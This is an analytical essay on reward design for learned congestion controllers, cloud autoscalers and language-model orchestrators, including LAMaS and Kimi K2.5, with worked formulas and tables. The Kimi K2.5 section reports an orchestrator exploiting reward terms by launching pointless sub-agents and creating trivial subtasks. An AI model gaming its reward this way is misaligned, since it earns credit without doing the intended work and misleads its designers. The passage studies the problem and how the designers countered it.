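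Aurora's reward gives it little incentive to avoid queues on fast links. Yet in tests from 1 to 128 megabits per second, it filled the link with far less delay than CUBIC. The likely explanation is that none of its neural network's inputs indicates the link's speed. The inputs are the trend of the delay, its ratio to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Aurora therefore probably responds to a growing queue on a fast link as it learned to on slow ones, where queues reduced its reward substantially.

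The loss term helps on unreliable links. If a link drops 1% of packets at random, the sender loses 20 points at every sending rate, so slowing down does not reduce the penalty. On a 30-megabit link with such losses, Aurora kept its throughput high, while CUBIC, which slows down after every loss, left much of the link's capacity unused.

The discount factor γ makes a reward k steps ahead count γ^k times as much as an immediate one, so a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its value with γ = 0.99 and 0.1% with γ = 0.5. With the three coefficients unchanged, training Aurora with γ = 0.99 produced good results fastest, and γ = 0.5 eventually gave a reasonable policy. With γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, Aurora learned nothing useful.

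### Vivace

Vivace, the subject of *PCC Vivace* (2018), has no training phase. Each sender adjusts its rate by trial while it runs, as GenCC's controllers do. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (2025) gives the general form of the utility, which with other letters is

a·xⁿ − b·x·L − c·x·(dRTT/dt).

Here x is the sending rate, L is the share of packets lost, and dRTT/dt is the rate at which the round-trip time changes. The designer sets a, b, c and n.

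The last term in Vivace's score penalises queue growth, so a long queue that stays the same length incurs no penalty. Suppose a sender puts 10.5 megabits per second onto a 10-megabit-per-second line. The round trip lengthens by 50 milliseconds every second, so dRTT/dt is 0.05. After four seconds the sender drops to exactly 10 megabits per second, and the term falls to zero, although every packet still waits an extra 200 milliseconds. Aurora's reward would subtract 200 points for that queue at every step. Vivace's score still rewards draining the queue, because dRTT/dt is negative while the queue shrinks and the term then adds to the score.

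Both penalties are multiplied by the sending rate, which makes the formula less sensitive to link speed than Aurora's. When the exponent n is close to 1, going from 10 to 100 megabits per second raises all three terms by similar factors. An n below 1 also favours equal shares, as a positive α does in alpha-fair utility (n = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1).

Operators can adjust these preferences. The source code of WebRTC, software for calls in web browsers, includes a version of Vivace's utility function with separate settings for the exponent and the coefficients. Slides presented at the IETF, the Internet's main standards body, list as an advantage of Vivace that different senders can use different utility functions.

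### Orca

Orca combines CUBIC, which changes the congestion window after each acknowledgement, with a neural network that corrects the window at longer intervals. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) describes Orca's reward as incorporating the power ratio.

Power puts far more weight on delay than Aurora's reward does. On a 100-megabit link with 80 milliseconds of travel time, a sender that maximises power should give up as much as 9% of its throughput to remove 8 milliseconds of queueing, while one that maximises Aurora's reward should give up 0.01%. The two formulas alone would suggest that Orca keeps very short queues.

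### Learned and hand-written controllers compared

Mazilu and colleagues tested Orca, Vivace and two newer learned controllers, Sage and Astraea, against CUBIC and BBRv3. They ran the real programs over emulated links on a single computer and measured 6,270 connections in 404 hours. In most tests the link carried 100 megabits per second. The buffer held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the data in transit when the link was fully used but had no queue, so filling the buffer increased the round-trip time by 20%, 100% or 400%.

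Orca did not keep queues very short, and it had the longest delays of the three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Mazilu and colleagues attributed these delays to aggressive sending and a tolerance for lost packets. Orca's designers had also argued that power, together with CUBIC's way of adjusting the window, would make connections share fairly, but with the medium buffer, one of two identical connections got more than twice the throughput of the other. This unfairness is less surprising than the long delays, because a connection's own power depends on other connections' throughput only through the delay.

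Astraea's reward includes an explicit fairness term. Two connections shared bandwidth almost equally at round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range used in training. At 160 milliseconds and above, the split was less equal, and with four connections at 200 milliseconds, the first to start left all the later ones with far less than a fair share. The reward was the same throughout, so this failure comes from the training range.

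The clearest failure that Mazilu and colleagues trace to a reward occurs when Astraea shares a link with CUBIC. Astraea's reward penalises delay, so Astraea slows down as CUBIC fills the buffer, and with large buffers CUBIC takes almost the whole link. The division is more even with the smallest buffer, where a full queue adds little delay. The reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astraea also scores poorly under it. Slowing down improves the score only if the competitor slows down too, but CUBIC refills whatever space Astraea frees, leaving Astraea with low throughput and long delays.

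The hardest test for the learned controllers changed the link speed (1 to 100 megabits per second) and the round-trip time (20 to 200 milliseconds) at random every ten seconds. CUBIC followed the changes best, with BBR close behind. Astraea achieved less than half of the available throughput, and Sage did worse. Sage had learned from recordings of older schemes in which the link speed changed only in fixed steps and the round-trip time never changed. In Astraea's training, both stayed constant during each run.

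Mazilu and colleagues also blame the reward functions of Orca and Astraea, because both use the shortest round-trip time or the highest throughput seen so far. When the route becomes longer, the added travel time looks like queuing delay when compared with the old minimum. This explanation of the policies' behavior is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of power as a reward. Dividing power by an outdated best value scales the scores of all sending rates equally, so the best rate stays the same. Slowing down lowers power without shortening the route. A policy that slows down anyway has learned to treat every long round trip as a sign of congestion, and training on routes that change could correct that.

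Vivace failed in a different way. When two of its connections had different round-trip times, the one with the shorter time dominated, probably because Vivace updates a connection's rate once per round trip and so updated that one more often. Both senders had the same utility function, and neither had been trained.

Random packet loss reversed the result. With a fixed round trip of 100 milliseconds and up to 5% of packets lost, CUBIC and BBR slowed drastically, while Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than in the previous test. Vivace did better than those three.

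Aurora was left out because an earlier study by the same group had found that it took nearly all the bandwidth from its competitors. The formula helps explain this behavior, because on a 30-megabit link, taking another 10% of the capacity adds 2,500 points, while the loss term can subtract at most 2,000. Aurora had also never trained on a link with a competitor.

None of these comparisons involved retraining a controller with only the reward changed. The causes that Mazilu and colleagues give are therefore only plausible interpretations of what they observed. They acknowledge this when they warn that the learned policies are black boxes.

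### One violation against a hundred replicas

Rewards for autoscaling are often easier to read, because one term is an amount of money. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained autoscalers with the reward

−(0.01 × replicas + 1.0 × violation),

where "violation" is 1 if the service breaks its SLO during a 15-second step and 0 otherwise. Running one more replica for a step costs 0.01 dollars. It is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a violation in that step by more than one percentage point, leaving later steps aside. A violation costs as much as 100 replicas for one step.

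The reward function prices a replica at 0.01 dollars every 15 seconds, or 2.40 dollars an hour, but Zhang and colleagues describe this as an approximation of a cloud price of 0.04 dollars per processor-hour. At the cloud price, a replica with one processor would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a violation by 0.017 percentage points. An operator who read the reward as a statement of policy would be wrong about one price or the other by a factor of 60.

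The benchmark compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms with a rule based on the standard Kubernetes autoscaler. The rule multiplies the number of replicas by processor use divided by 70% and rounds up, so four replicas at 90% become six. Every algorithm trained for 50,000 steps on a load that wandered at random, five times with different random seeds. The researchers then tested the policies on six kinds of load for a simulated hour each. This table compares the rule with PPO and SAC, two of the more successful algorithms:

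| Load | Violations, rule | Violations, PPO | Violations, SAC | Extra cost of PPO | Extra cost of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random walk | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

On four of the six loads, the rule cost less than PPO and SAC and had no more violations than either, so it beats both on those loads however cost and violations are weighted. The rule had the fewest violations on the sudden spike, although Zhang and colleagues credit learning with an advantage on that load too.

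The benchmark's main result, that the rule is cheapest on all six loads, is weak evidence against the learned controllers. The reward penalizes one violation as much as 100 replicas, so a controller that follows it should add replicas freely to avoid violations. On the bursty load, PPO used about half a replica more than the rule, which lowered its reward by less than 2 points over the hour, and avoided 16 violations worth 16 points. PPO therefore did much better than the rule on the reward it was trained on. The rule was not tuned for this reward in the same way. The benchmark tested it only with a 70% target, and a 50% target would have kept more capacity in reserve and might have removed PPO's advantage.

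The totals also need some caution, because two replicas for an hour should cost 4.80 dollars at the stated price, but the reported totals are fractions of a cent. Some of the violation counts for other algorithms also exceed the 240 steps in a run. The direction of the comparisons is probably sound, but the sizes of the reported differences may be unreliable.

### An efficiency term that idle machines can satisfy

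Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, built an autoscaler for small cloud functions that run close to their users. Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- Response time has a weight of 0.55. The term is 1 up to 20 milliseconds, falls steadily to 0.5 at 50 milliseconds, and is negative beyond that, with a floor of −1.
- Processor use has a weight of 0.25. The term is 1 when use is within 10 percentage points of a target, and falls towards 0 further away.
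- Successful requests have a weight of 0.12. The term is 1 if at least 99% succeed and negative otherwise.
- Stability has a weight of 0.08. The term is 0 if the number of replicas stays the same, and becomes more negative the more it changes.

The researchers chose the weights by repeated trials, guided by the priority they wanted each goal to have. The response-time weight is about twice the processor weight, but response time can change the reward by more than four times as much. Its term can move by 2 points, from −1 to 1, and the processor term by only 1, so the largest changes they can make to the reward are 1.1 and 0.25.

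Shaikh and colleagues call the processor term resource efficiency, but it measures processor use against a target that the controller chooses from 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In the tests, the controller chose 30% most of the time, and processor use averaged about 16% of what the replicas had requested. At 16%, the term is worth 0.92 with a target of 30%, 0.63 with 50% and 0.11 with 90%. By choosing the lowest target, the controller gets more replicas, faster responses and a nearly perfect efficiency score. Shaikh and colleagues designed the term this way deliberately, to reward the controller for reaching the target it sets and to keep it stable. Raising the term's weight above 0.25 may well not lower an operator's bill.

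The researchers tested the reward weights by changing each by 50% in both directions and recalculating every autoscaler's average reward. Their own autoscaler stayed first in all cases, including 81 combinations in which all four weights varied together. Because the test used records of finished runs, it shows that the ranking of these autoscalers doesn't depend on the exact weights, but it cannot show how a controller trained with other weights would behave. An operator would need to know that before adjusting them.

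### The same reward, very different controllers

The same paper provides a striking example of how loosely a reward determines behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues trained a simpler neural network on the same reward, with one layer of memory instead of two and no mechanism for weighting recent observations. These are averages over ten runs of each:

| | Full network | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 11.7 | 1.26 |
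| Mean response time | 23 ms | 60 ms |
| Steps with a mean response within 50 ms | 98.8% | 49.6% |
| Average reward | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second controller scored badly on the same formula, although its behaviour alone would suggest that its designers cared mostly about saving money. Even the trained full network used about 7 replicas instead of 24 when the researchers gave it only the latest observation rather than the last eight. They tested this in a single run on each of two clusters.

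Zhang and colleagues found larger differences. An algorithm called DDPG ended with a single replica in all five training runs and had hundreds of violations on most loads. DDPG trained on the same reward as PPO, which penalised a violation as heavily as 100 replicas, although Zhang and colleagues take the result as a warning against minimising cost without regard to the SLO. DDPG failed to learn, probably because it produces continuous numbers, which a wrapper rounded to whole changes in replicas, so small adjustments to the policy usually had no effect on the reward. Training may also have been too short.

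Another algorithm, TD3, produced inconsistent results across five runs that differed only in random seed. Its average results are what one would expect if three runs ended with one replica and the other two near the maximum of ten.

A change to the reward may have less effect than its designer expects, or may affect situations the designer did not intend. Some changes do not alter the best policy. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rescaled their reward to run from −1 to 0, which preserves the order of all outcomes but can make training more stable. Other changes matter only in a few situations. Raising the penalty for a violation from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers the threshold for adding a replica from 1 percentage point to 0.67, so the best decision changes only when a replica's benefit lies between those two figures. If training was already far from the optimum, the effect of even a large change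 may be hard to distinguish from the differences between random seeds.

The reliable way to learn a weight's effect is to retrain the controller several times at each of several values and compare the resulting behavior. Feeding the weights to a single policy as inputs, as MOCC does, reduces the training needed. None of the autoscaling results here come from such an experiment.

### Fixed, linear and quadratic penalties

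Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, use a shorter reward,

1.0 × processor utilisation − 2.0 × late,

where "late" is 1 if the response time exceeds 4,000 milliseconds and 0 otherwise. With utilisation on a scale from 0 to 1, as their normalised data suggest, avoiding a late response is worth more than any possible gain in utilisation. On a percentage scale, two percentage points of utilisation would cancel the penalty. A table of example rewards in the paper, from 6.5 to 9.5, doesn't fit either scale.

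The penalty for a late response is 2.0, however late it is. Suppose the next response will be late with either four or five replicas, and utilisation will be 95% with four and 76% with five. The rewards are −1.05 and −1.24 respectively, so the controller gets a higher reward for using fewer replicas, even though users are already waiting too long.

The incentive to remove machines follows from the formula, but Kumar and colleagues report no case in which their controller acted on it. It might not do so because training also counts later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.95. If the fifth replica clears the backlog and ends the lateness one step earlier, it is worth its lower utilisation as long as this happens within about eight steps. The incentive remains in a long overload, or when the service has no more machines to add.

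The results come from a simulation, and they show the effect of the software around the policy more than the effect of the reward. A simple threshold rule reached 51.1% utilisation with 13.2% late responses. The learned policy alone did worse on both, with 47.3% and 17.7%. When a separate program applied only 60% of each change in replicas, the figures improved to 52.2% and 11.8%. The comparison is doubtful because the paper also reports the figures for the learned policy alone as the results of a different algorithm.

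A penalty that grows with lateness removes the incentive. Take a service that has 48 machine-seconds of work to finish, so that n machines respond in 48/n seconds, with a limit of 4 seconds. Each machine costs 1. The fixed penalty is 16 for any late response, the linear one is 4 per second over the limit, and the quadratic one is the square of the seconds over the limit. All three charge 16 for a response that is 4 seconds late. The last three columns give the total cost of machines and penalty:

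| Machines | Response time | Fixed | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 s | 17 | 177 | 1,937 |
| 4 | 12 s | 20 | 36 | 68 |
| 6 | 8 s | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 8 | 6 s | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 4.8 s | 26 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 4 s | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With 12 machines available, the service should run all 12 under the fixed or linear penalty and respond on time. Under the quadratic penalty, it should run 10 and respond 0.8 seconds late. If a failure leaves only 8 machines, no choice meets the limit. The service should then run all 8 under the linear or quadratic penalty and respond in 6 seconds, but under the fixed penalty it should run only one and respond in 48 seconds.

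The quadratic penalty is almost zero just above the limit, so it lets the service run slightly late. Removing the twelfth machine saves 1 and makes the response 0.36 seconds late, which adds a penalty of only 0.13. A higher coefficient would reduce the lateness but would never eliminate it if machines came in arbitrarily small units. A linear penalty keeps the response within the limit as long as its coefficient exceeds the shadow price, which is about 3 per second at 12 machines. The linear form therefore suits an operator whose contract sets a strict limit. The quadratic form is better for a service whose users hardly notice a small delay but leave after a long one.

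A fixed penalty can also be right when a late result is worthless. If a bid arrives after an auction has closed, the operator loses the same amount whether it is one second late or forty, so using more machines on it would be a waste. The single machine in the example is the correct choice in that case, but it is plainly wrong for a web page that people are still waiting for.

Growing penalties are harder to train with. In the example, the quadratic penalty is 1,936 for one machine and 4 for eight machines, so a few very slow steps early in training can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Designers often cap the penalty for this reason, but it is then flat again beyond the cap. In the reward of Shaikh and colleagues, the response-time term reaches its floor of −1 at 250 milliseconds, if the formula measures time in seconds, as its constants suggest. A response after two seconds would then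 score the same on that term as one after 250 milliseconds. A cap should therefore lie beyond any delay that the controller could still reduce.

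## Language-model systems that weigh computation against waiting

A cloud operator who rents more machines delivers the same web pages sooner. With a language model, extra computation can also improve the answer, so quality becomes a third term in the objective, alongside resource use and delay.

A language model writes its output as tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, which often makes the answer better but keeps the user waiting. A system can also use extra tokens to run several copies of a model side by side, which shortens the wait. A weighted sum for such a system is

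value × quality − price × tokens − w × T,

where quality is the chance that the answer is right, value is what a right answer is worth, w is the delay weight and T is the time until the answer arrives.

### The value of a computation

Long before language models existed, AI researchers were asking when a program should stop computing and act. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each computation as an action whose value is the improvement it is expected to bring to the program's decision, minus the loss caused by the time it takes.

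Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents to a user and each second of waiting costs her 0.03 cents. The model's first answer is right 70% of the time. A 20-second check would raise this to 80%, which adds 1 cent of expected value and costs 0.6 cents in waiting, so the model should run it. If a second 20-second check would raise accuracy only to 84%, it would add 0.4 cents and cost another 0.6 cents, so the model should answer without running it.

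A computation can also be worthless because it cannot change the decision, as Liu (1999) notes in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, in a summary of a later book by Russell and Wefald. If one flight is so much cheaper than another that no further search could reverse the recommendation, more searching only increases confidence in the same recommendation.

The simplest way to weigh computation against waiting is to compare answering now with answering after one more step. This works if each step improves the answer less than the previous step did and costs at least as much. It fails if a step helps only in combination with a later one. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and each second of waiting costs 0.03 cents. Half a calculation leaves the chance of a right answer at 70%, and the complete calculation raises it to 90%. If each half takes 20 seconds, the whole calculation gains 2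 cents for 1.2 cents of waiting. But the first half alone gains nothing, so a program that looks only one step ahead never starts. The same problem can arise when a language model reasons, because an unfinished derivation may not improve the answer.

The program must also estimate the gain before it does the work, and a careful estimate takes time too.

### Total tokens and the longest chain

When a system splits up its work, the option that uses fewer resources can take longer. For example, a model that writes 100 tokens per second might be given a question with four subtasks of 1,000 tokens each. One copy can do the subtasks in turn, or four copies can do one each in parallel, with 500 tokens of overhead per copy for instructions and reporting.

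| | In series | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens in the longest chain | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Time | 40 s | 15 s |

The parallel plan saves 25 seconds but uses 2,000 more tokens, so it is better if saving a second is worth more than 80 tokens. At 10 dollars per million tokens, 80 tokens cost 0.08 cents, so the plan costs just under 3 dollars per hour saved. Most people waiting for an answer would pay that, but there is no reason to pay it for an overnight job.

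A penalty on total tokens selects the serial plan, while a penalty on the longest chain selects the parallel one. Neither penalty alone captures the 80-token threshold. A designer who penalises total tokens in the hope of faster answers may get slower ones, because the penalty discourages splitting the work. If only the longest chain is penalised, tokens outside it don't count, so the objective would favour the parallel plan until the overhead reached 3,000 tokens per copy. At that point the system would be using 16,000 tokens for 4,000 tokens of work.

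An uneven split also saves less time. If one subtask needs 2,500 tokens and the others 500 each, the longest chain is 3,000 tokens, and the parallel plan takes 30 seconds. The plan still uses 2,000 extra tokens but saves only 10 seconds, so it is better only if a second saved is worth more than 200 tokens.

### Training an orchestrator to save time

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a controller on an objective that contains all three terms. In their system, LAMaS, a small neural network called the orchestrator decides which agents to run for each question and in what order. Each agent consists of one or more language-model calls that do a particular job, such as drafting a solution, writing and running code, or picking the most consistent of several answers.

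The orchestrator's goal is to minimise a weighted sum of time and money while keeping average accuracy at or above a floor. It trains on the reward

m × correct/floor − 0.005 × seconds − 3.0 × dollars,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The multiplier m starts at 1 and follows a Lagrangian update, so it rises when accuracy is below the floor and falls when accuracy is above it. The researchers set the floor at the accuracy of the same orchestrator trained without a latency penalty.

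Under the two fixed weights, a second of waiting carries the same penalty as spending a sixth of a cent, or 6 dollars an hour. LAMaS took 11.7 seconds and spent 0.08 cents on an average question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The penalty for time was therefore about 25 times the penalty for money, so the reward did little to discourage the orchestrator from using tokens that added no delay.

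Latency depends on the longest chain of agents, so Shi and colleagues also adjusted the latency penalty for each agent. An agent on the longest chain receives the full penalty. If the longest chain through another agent takes only 40% as long, that agent receives 40% of the penalty. When they applied the full penalty to every agent instead, latency rose by 9% to 12% and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

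The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. This table gives accuracy and average time per question for a single direct call to the model, for an earlier orchestrator called MaAS that was trained on accuracy and cost, and for LAMaS with and without its latency penalty:

| Test | Single call | MaAS | LAMaS, no latency penalty | LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.5%, 5 s | 93.4%, 48 s | 93.6%, 16 s | 93.7%, 12 s |
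| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.7%, 10 s | 93.4%, 47 s | 95.7%, 36 s | 95.4%, 21 s |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.6%, 10 s | 52.7%, 110 s | 53.2%, 35 s | 53.3%, 28 s |
| MMLU-Pro (professional questions) | 54.5%, 3 s | 65.4%, 49 s | 66.3%, 22 s | 66.3%, 15 s |

Shi and colleagues report that LAMaS cut latency by 56% to 76% compared with MaAS. The latency penalty accounts for only part of this reduction. Adding the penalty to LAMaS reduced latency by 19% to 41% with almost no change in accuracy. But on GSM8K, LAMaS was already three times as fast as MaAS without the penalty, and their experiments do not show why.

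The accuracy floor may also have less effect than its name suggests, because the multiplier m can hardly change. Each update changes m by 0.01 times the relative shortfall in accuracy. The HumanEval training set has 33 problems, so four passes in batches of four make 33 updates. If accuracy were 5% below the floor at every update, m would rise from 1 to less than 1.02. Shi and colleagues observe that m stayed near 1 on the two tests they plotted, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

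With m at 1, accuracy has a fixed weight, and on MATH one percentage point offsets a little under 4 seconds of delay. LAMaS was 2.7 points more accurate than a single call but took 18 seconds longer, so the single call, which was among the orchestrator's options, scores better on the reward. A strict accuracy floor would rule out the single call, but m would have to be almost 2 for LAMaS to score higher. The orchestrator still stayed accurate, perhaps because training was too short for it to find the quicker plan.

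The experiment with larger latency weights fits this interpretation. Raising the weight on each second from 0.005 to 0.05 cut the time on HumanEval from 21 seconds to 11, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.9%, which is below the floor. That drop amounts to only two of the 131 test problems, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Shi and colleagues also tested a plain latency penalty, with no floor, no adjustment for the longest chain and no early stopping. Accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 points lower than with the full system, and the time was only 2% to 11% shorter than with no latency penalty. This suggests that adding a delay term to a reward is not enough by itself. Because the test removed three features at once, it can't show how much of the accuracy loss came from removing the floor.

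### Stopping before every agent has run

The orchestrator makes its plan before any agent has produced an answer. If a plan has five agents vote on a multiple-choice question and the first three agree, the other two cannot change the result, but nobody could have known in advance that they would be unnecessary.

LAMaS therefore has a second, smaller neural network that decides, after each agent finishes, whether to cancel the agents that have not started. Its inputs are the share of agents that have finished, the share of their answers that agree, and a compressed description of the question. Shi and colleagues trained it to predict the difference between the reward for stopping at each point and the reward for finishing, which they measured by running every planned agent to the end.

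The program turns the predicted difference into a probability of stopping and draws at random, rather than stopping whenever the difference is positive. A prediction of no difference therefore leads to stopping half the time. Without early stopping, latency was 17% to 21% higher and cost was 16% to 25% higher, while accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points.

The researchers also compared the network with an ideal rule that knows the true difference in reward. The two agreed on 73.5% of decisions on HumanEval and 70.8% on MMLU-Pro. When the network chose to stop, the ideal rule would have continued about three times in ten. The ideal rule would have saved only two more seconds per question on each test.

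Agreement between agents is a convenient but imperfect signal for when to stop waiting. All the agents in these tests used the same language model, so three of them might agree because they misread the question in the same way. A fourth agent that worked differently might then be worth waiting for, despite the agreement among the first three.

### Which model for which role

A system with several roles can also use a different model for each, such as a cheap one to plan and an expensive one to solve. With ten candidate models and two roles, there are 100 possible assignments, and trying each on 200 questions takes 20,000 runs. In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) search for good assignments without testing them all in full.

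CC-Gittins produces a set of assignments that appear to be on the Pareto frontier, and the user picks one instead of supplying weights. The program has to weigh the value of each further test against the resources it uses, because assignments that take more resources to run also take more to test.

Two search procedures take turns, one looking for high quality and the other for low cost. Each gives every assignment a score called a Gittins index, which combines how good the assignment might be with the cost of testing it. When no further test is worth its cost, the procedure halves the weight it gives to cost and searches again. The search for quality therefore starts with inexpensive assignments and gradually accepts more expensive ones. Xie and colleagues show that, in a simplified case without uncertainty, the quality search's score equals quality minus a multiple of cost, so lowering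 the weight moves the search along the points that a weighted sum can select. The final list can include other points because the program builds it by comparing all assignments, using cautious estimates of quality and cost.

When waiting time matters too, the program adds a search procedure for low latency and another that scores each assignment by

min(quality, speed), where speed = 1 − latency/scale.

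An assignment is then only as good as the worse of its two measures. Three invented assignments, with a scale of 40 seconds, show how this differs from a weighted sum:

| Assignment | Quality | Latency | Speed | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 26 s | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.6 | 16 s | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 8 s | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The rule selects B, which no weighted sum of quality and speed would select. Improving the better measure also doesn't raise the score. If A's quality rose from 0.9 to 1, its score would still be 0.35.

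The rule has no explicit weights, but the scale acts as one. With a scale of 80 seconds, the speeds become 0.675, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule selects A. CC-Gittins fixes the scale after a few warm-up questions, without using any information about how long people are willing to wait. The rule only helps decide what to test next, so a poorly chosen scale mainly wastes some of the testing budget. Leaving out that information would be a serious fault if the rule chose the system that people end up using.

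Xie and colleagues evaluated the program on recorded results, where the true frontier was known. In a data-transformation task with five roles, it found an average of 98% of the frontier at 10% of the cost of testing everything, and 97% of its recommendations were on the frontier. At the same budget, it found only 58% of the frontier on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. When latency was included and the budget was raised to 30%, nearly every recommendation was on the frontier, but the program found only 80% of the frontier on HotpotQA and 54% on a set of mathematics questions. A user can therefore be more confident that a recommended assignment is on the frontier than that an omitted one is not.

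The latency figure is the total latency of all model calls. This is reasonable for a planner followed by a solver, since the solver has to wait for the planner. If agents ran in parallel, the total would overstate the wait, and the program would undervalue splitting the work. A charge on total tokens also undervalues splitting the work.

### Penalties on length

Designers can also build the trade-off into the language model during training, by subtracting an amount from the reward for every token it writes. The effect varies from question to question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the model can write either 500 or 4,000 tokens:

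| Question | Chance right, 500 tokens | Chance right, 4,000 tokens | Penalty per 1,000 tokens above which short is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 0.006 |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 0.114 |
| Very hard | 2% | 10% | 0.023 |

A penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens makes the model brief on easy questions without shortening its long reasoning on the others. At 0.05, the model should also give up on the very hard question, because 3,500 more tokens add 0.175 points of penalty and raise the expected reward by only 0.08. If such questions are rare, average accuracy would barely change, but someone who used the model because the question was very hard would notice at once.

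### Kimi K2.5 and the longest chain of steps

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a limit on the longest chain to teach a model to divide its work. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of the model, the orchestrator, can launch sub-agents and give them parts of a task. Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of them made the mistake.

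The team measures time in critical steps. For each stage of a task, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 12, 8 and 5 steps, and one more to write the answer, the task takes 14 critical steps and 27 steps in total. Training limits the critical steps, and many training tasks are too large for a single agent to finish within that limit. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide the work, even though it is not instructed to.

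The limit alone was evidently not enough. An orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, a failure the team calls serial collapse, and then it never discovers that dividing the work would pay. So the team added two terms to the reward for solving the task:

solution quality + λ₁ × sub-agents launched + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished.

Because launches are rewarded, the orchestrator can earn reward by launching many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which the team calls spurious parallelism. The reward for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this, but the orchestrator can exploit it too, by creating trivial subtasks that are easy to finish. The team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the solution counts, within the limit on steps.

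This is a sensible use of a faulty objective because the extra terms help the orchestrator try something it would otherwise avoid, and they disappear before it can gain much by exploiting them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such training methods, gives the same explanation for removing the terms. But it describes the λ₁ term as a reward for genuine speedup over working in series, whereas the Kimi Team describes it as a reward for launching sub-agents. Under a reward for genuine speedup, the orchestrator would earn nothing for launching pointless sub-agents.

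Moonshot, the developer, reports that latency on searches covering many sources was up to 4.5 times lower than with a single agent. It also reports that the F1 score, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. According to the review, Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

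Extra sub-agents still don't count against the limit as long as they are no slower than the slowest one. In the example above, a fourth sub-agent that takes 12 steps would raise the total from 27 steps to 39 but leave the critical steps at 14, so the orchestrator should launch it if it improves the answer even slightly. By the next version, K2.6, the number of possible sub-agents had grown from 100 to 300, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. An operator who pays for every token would want the objective to penalize total steps as well.

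### Routers and effort settings

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT chose automatically between giving a quick answer and a more considered one. A router sent each request to one of several models and switched to deeper reasoning for requests it classified as needing it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

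OpenAI also used the router to give some messages extra care rather than a faster reply. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a test in which the system could switch to a reasoning model for a single message if the conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. OpenAI presented the change as giving users a choice, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described it as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives speed as the likely reason, since reasoning models can take several minutes and most users don't want to wait.

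The change alone does not show which explanation is right. Instant was both the fastest and the cheapest model in its series, so a company would have made it the default whether it had raised its weight on delay or on cost. A model that answers sooner but costs more to run would be a better test.

Which terms count also depends on who makes the choice. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 90%, takes 57 seconds longer and costs the operator 2 cents. A user who values a right answer at 20 cents and a second of waiting at 0.05 cents should switch reasoning on, because the better odds are worth 4 cents to her and the wait costs her 2.85 cents. If the operator's 2 cents are included, the total cost exceeds the benefit by 0.85 cents. A user on a free or flat-rate plan has no reason to consider the operator's cost, which is why such plans need usage limits. An operator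 that considered only its own costs would make the opposite mistake and never offer reasoning.

Users on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept automatic switching, but it became less prominent in March 2026, when OpenAI gave them a menu of Instant, Thinking and Pro and made automatic switching an option under "Configure", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By September, users could choose a model and reasoning effort for voice conversations with the same controls as for text, according to OpenAI's release notes.

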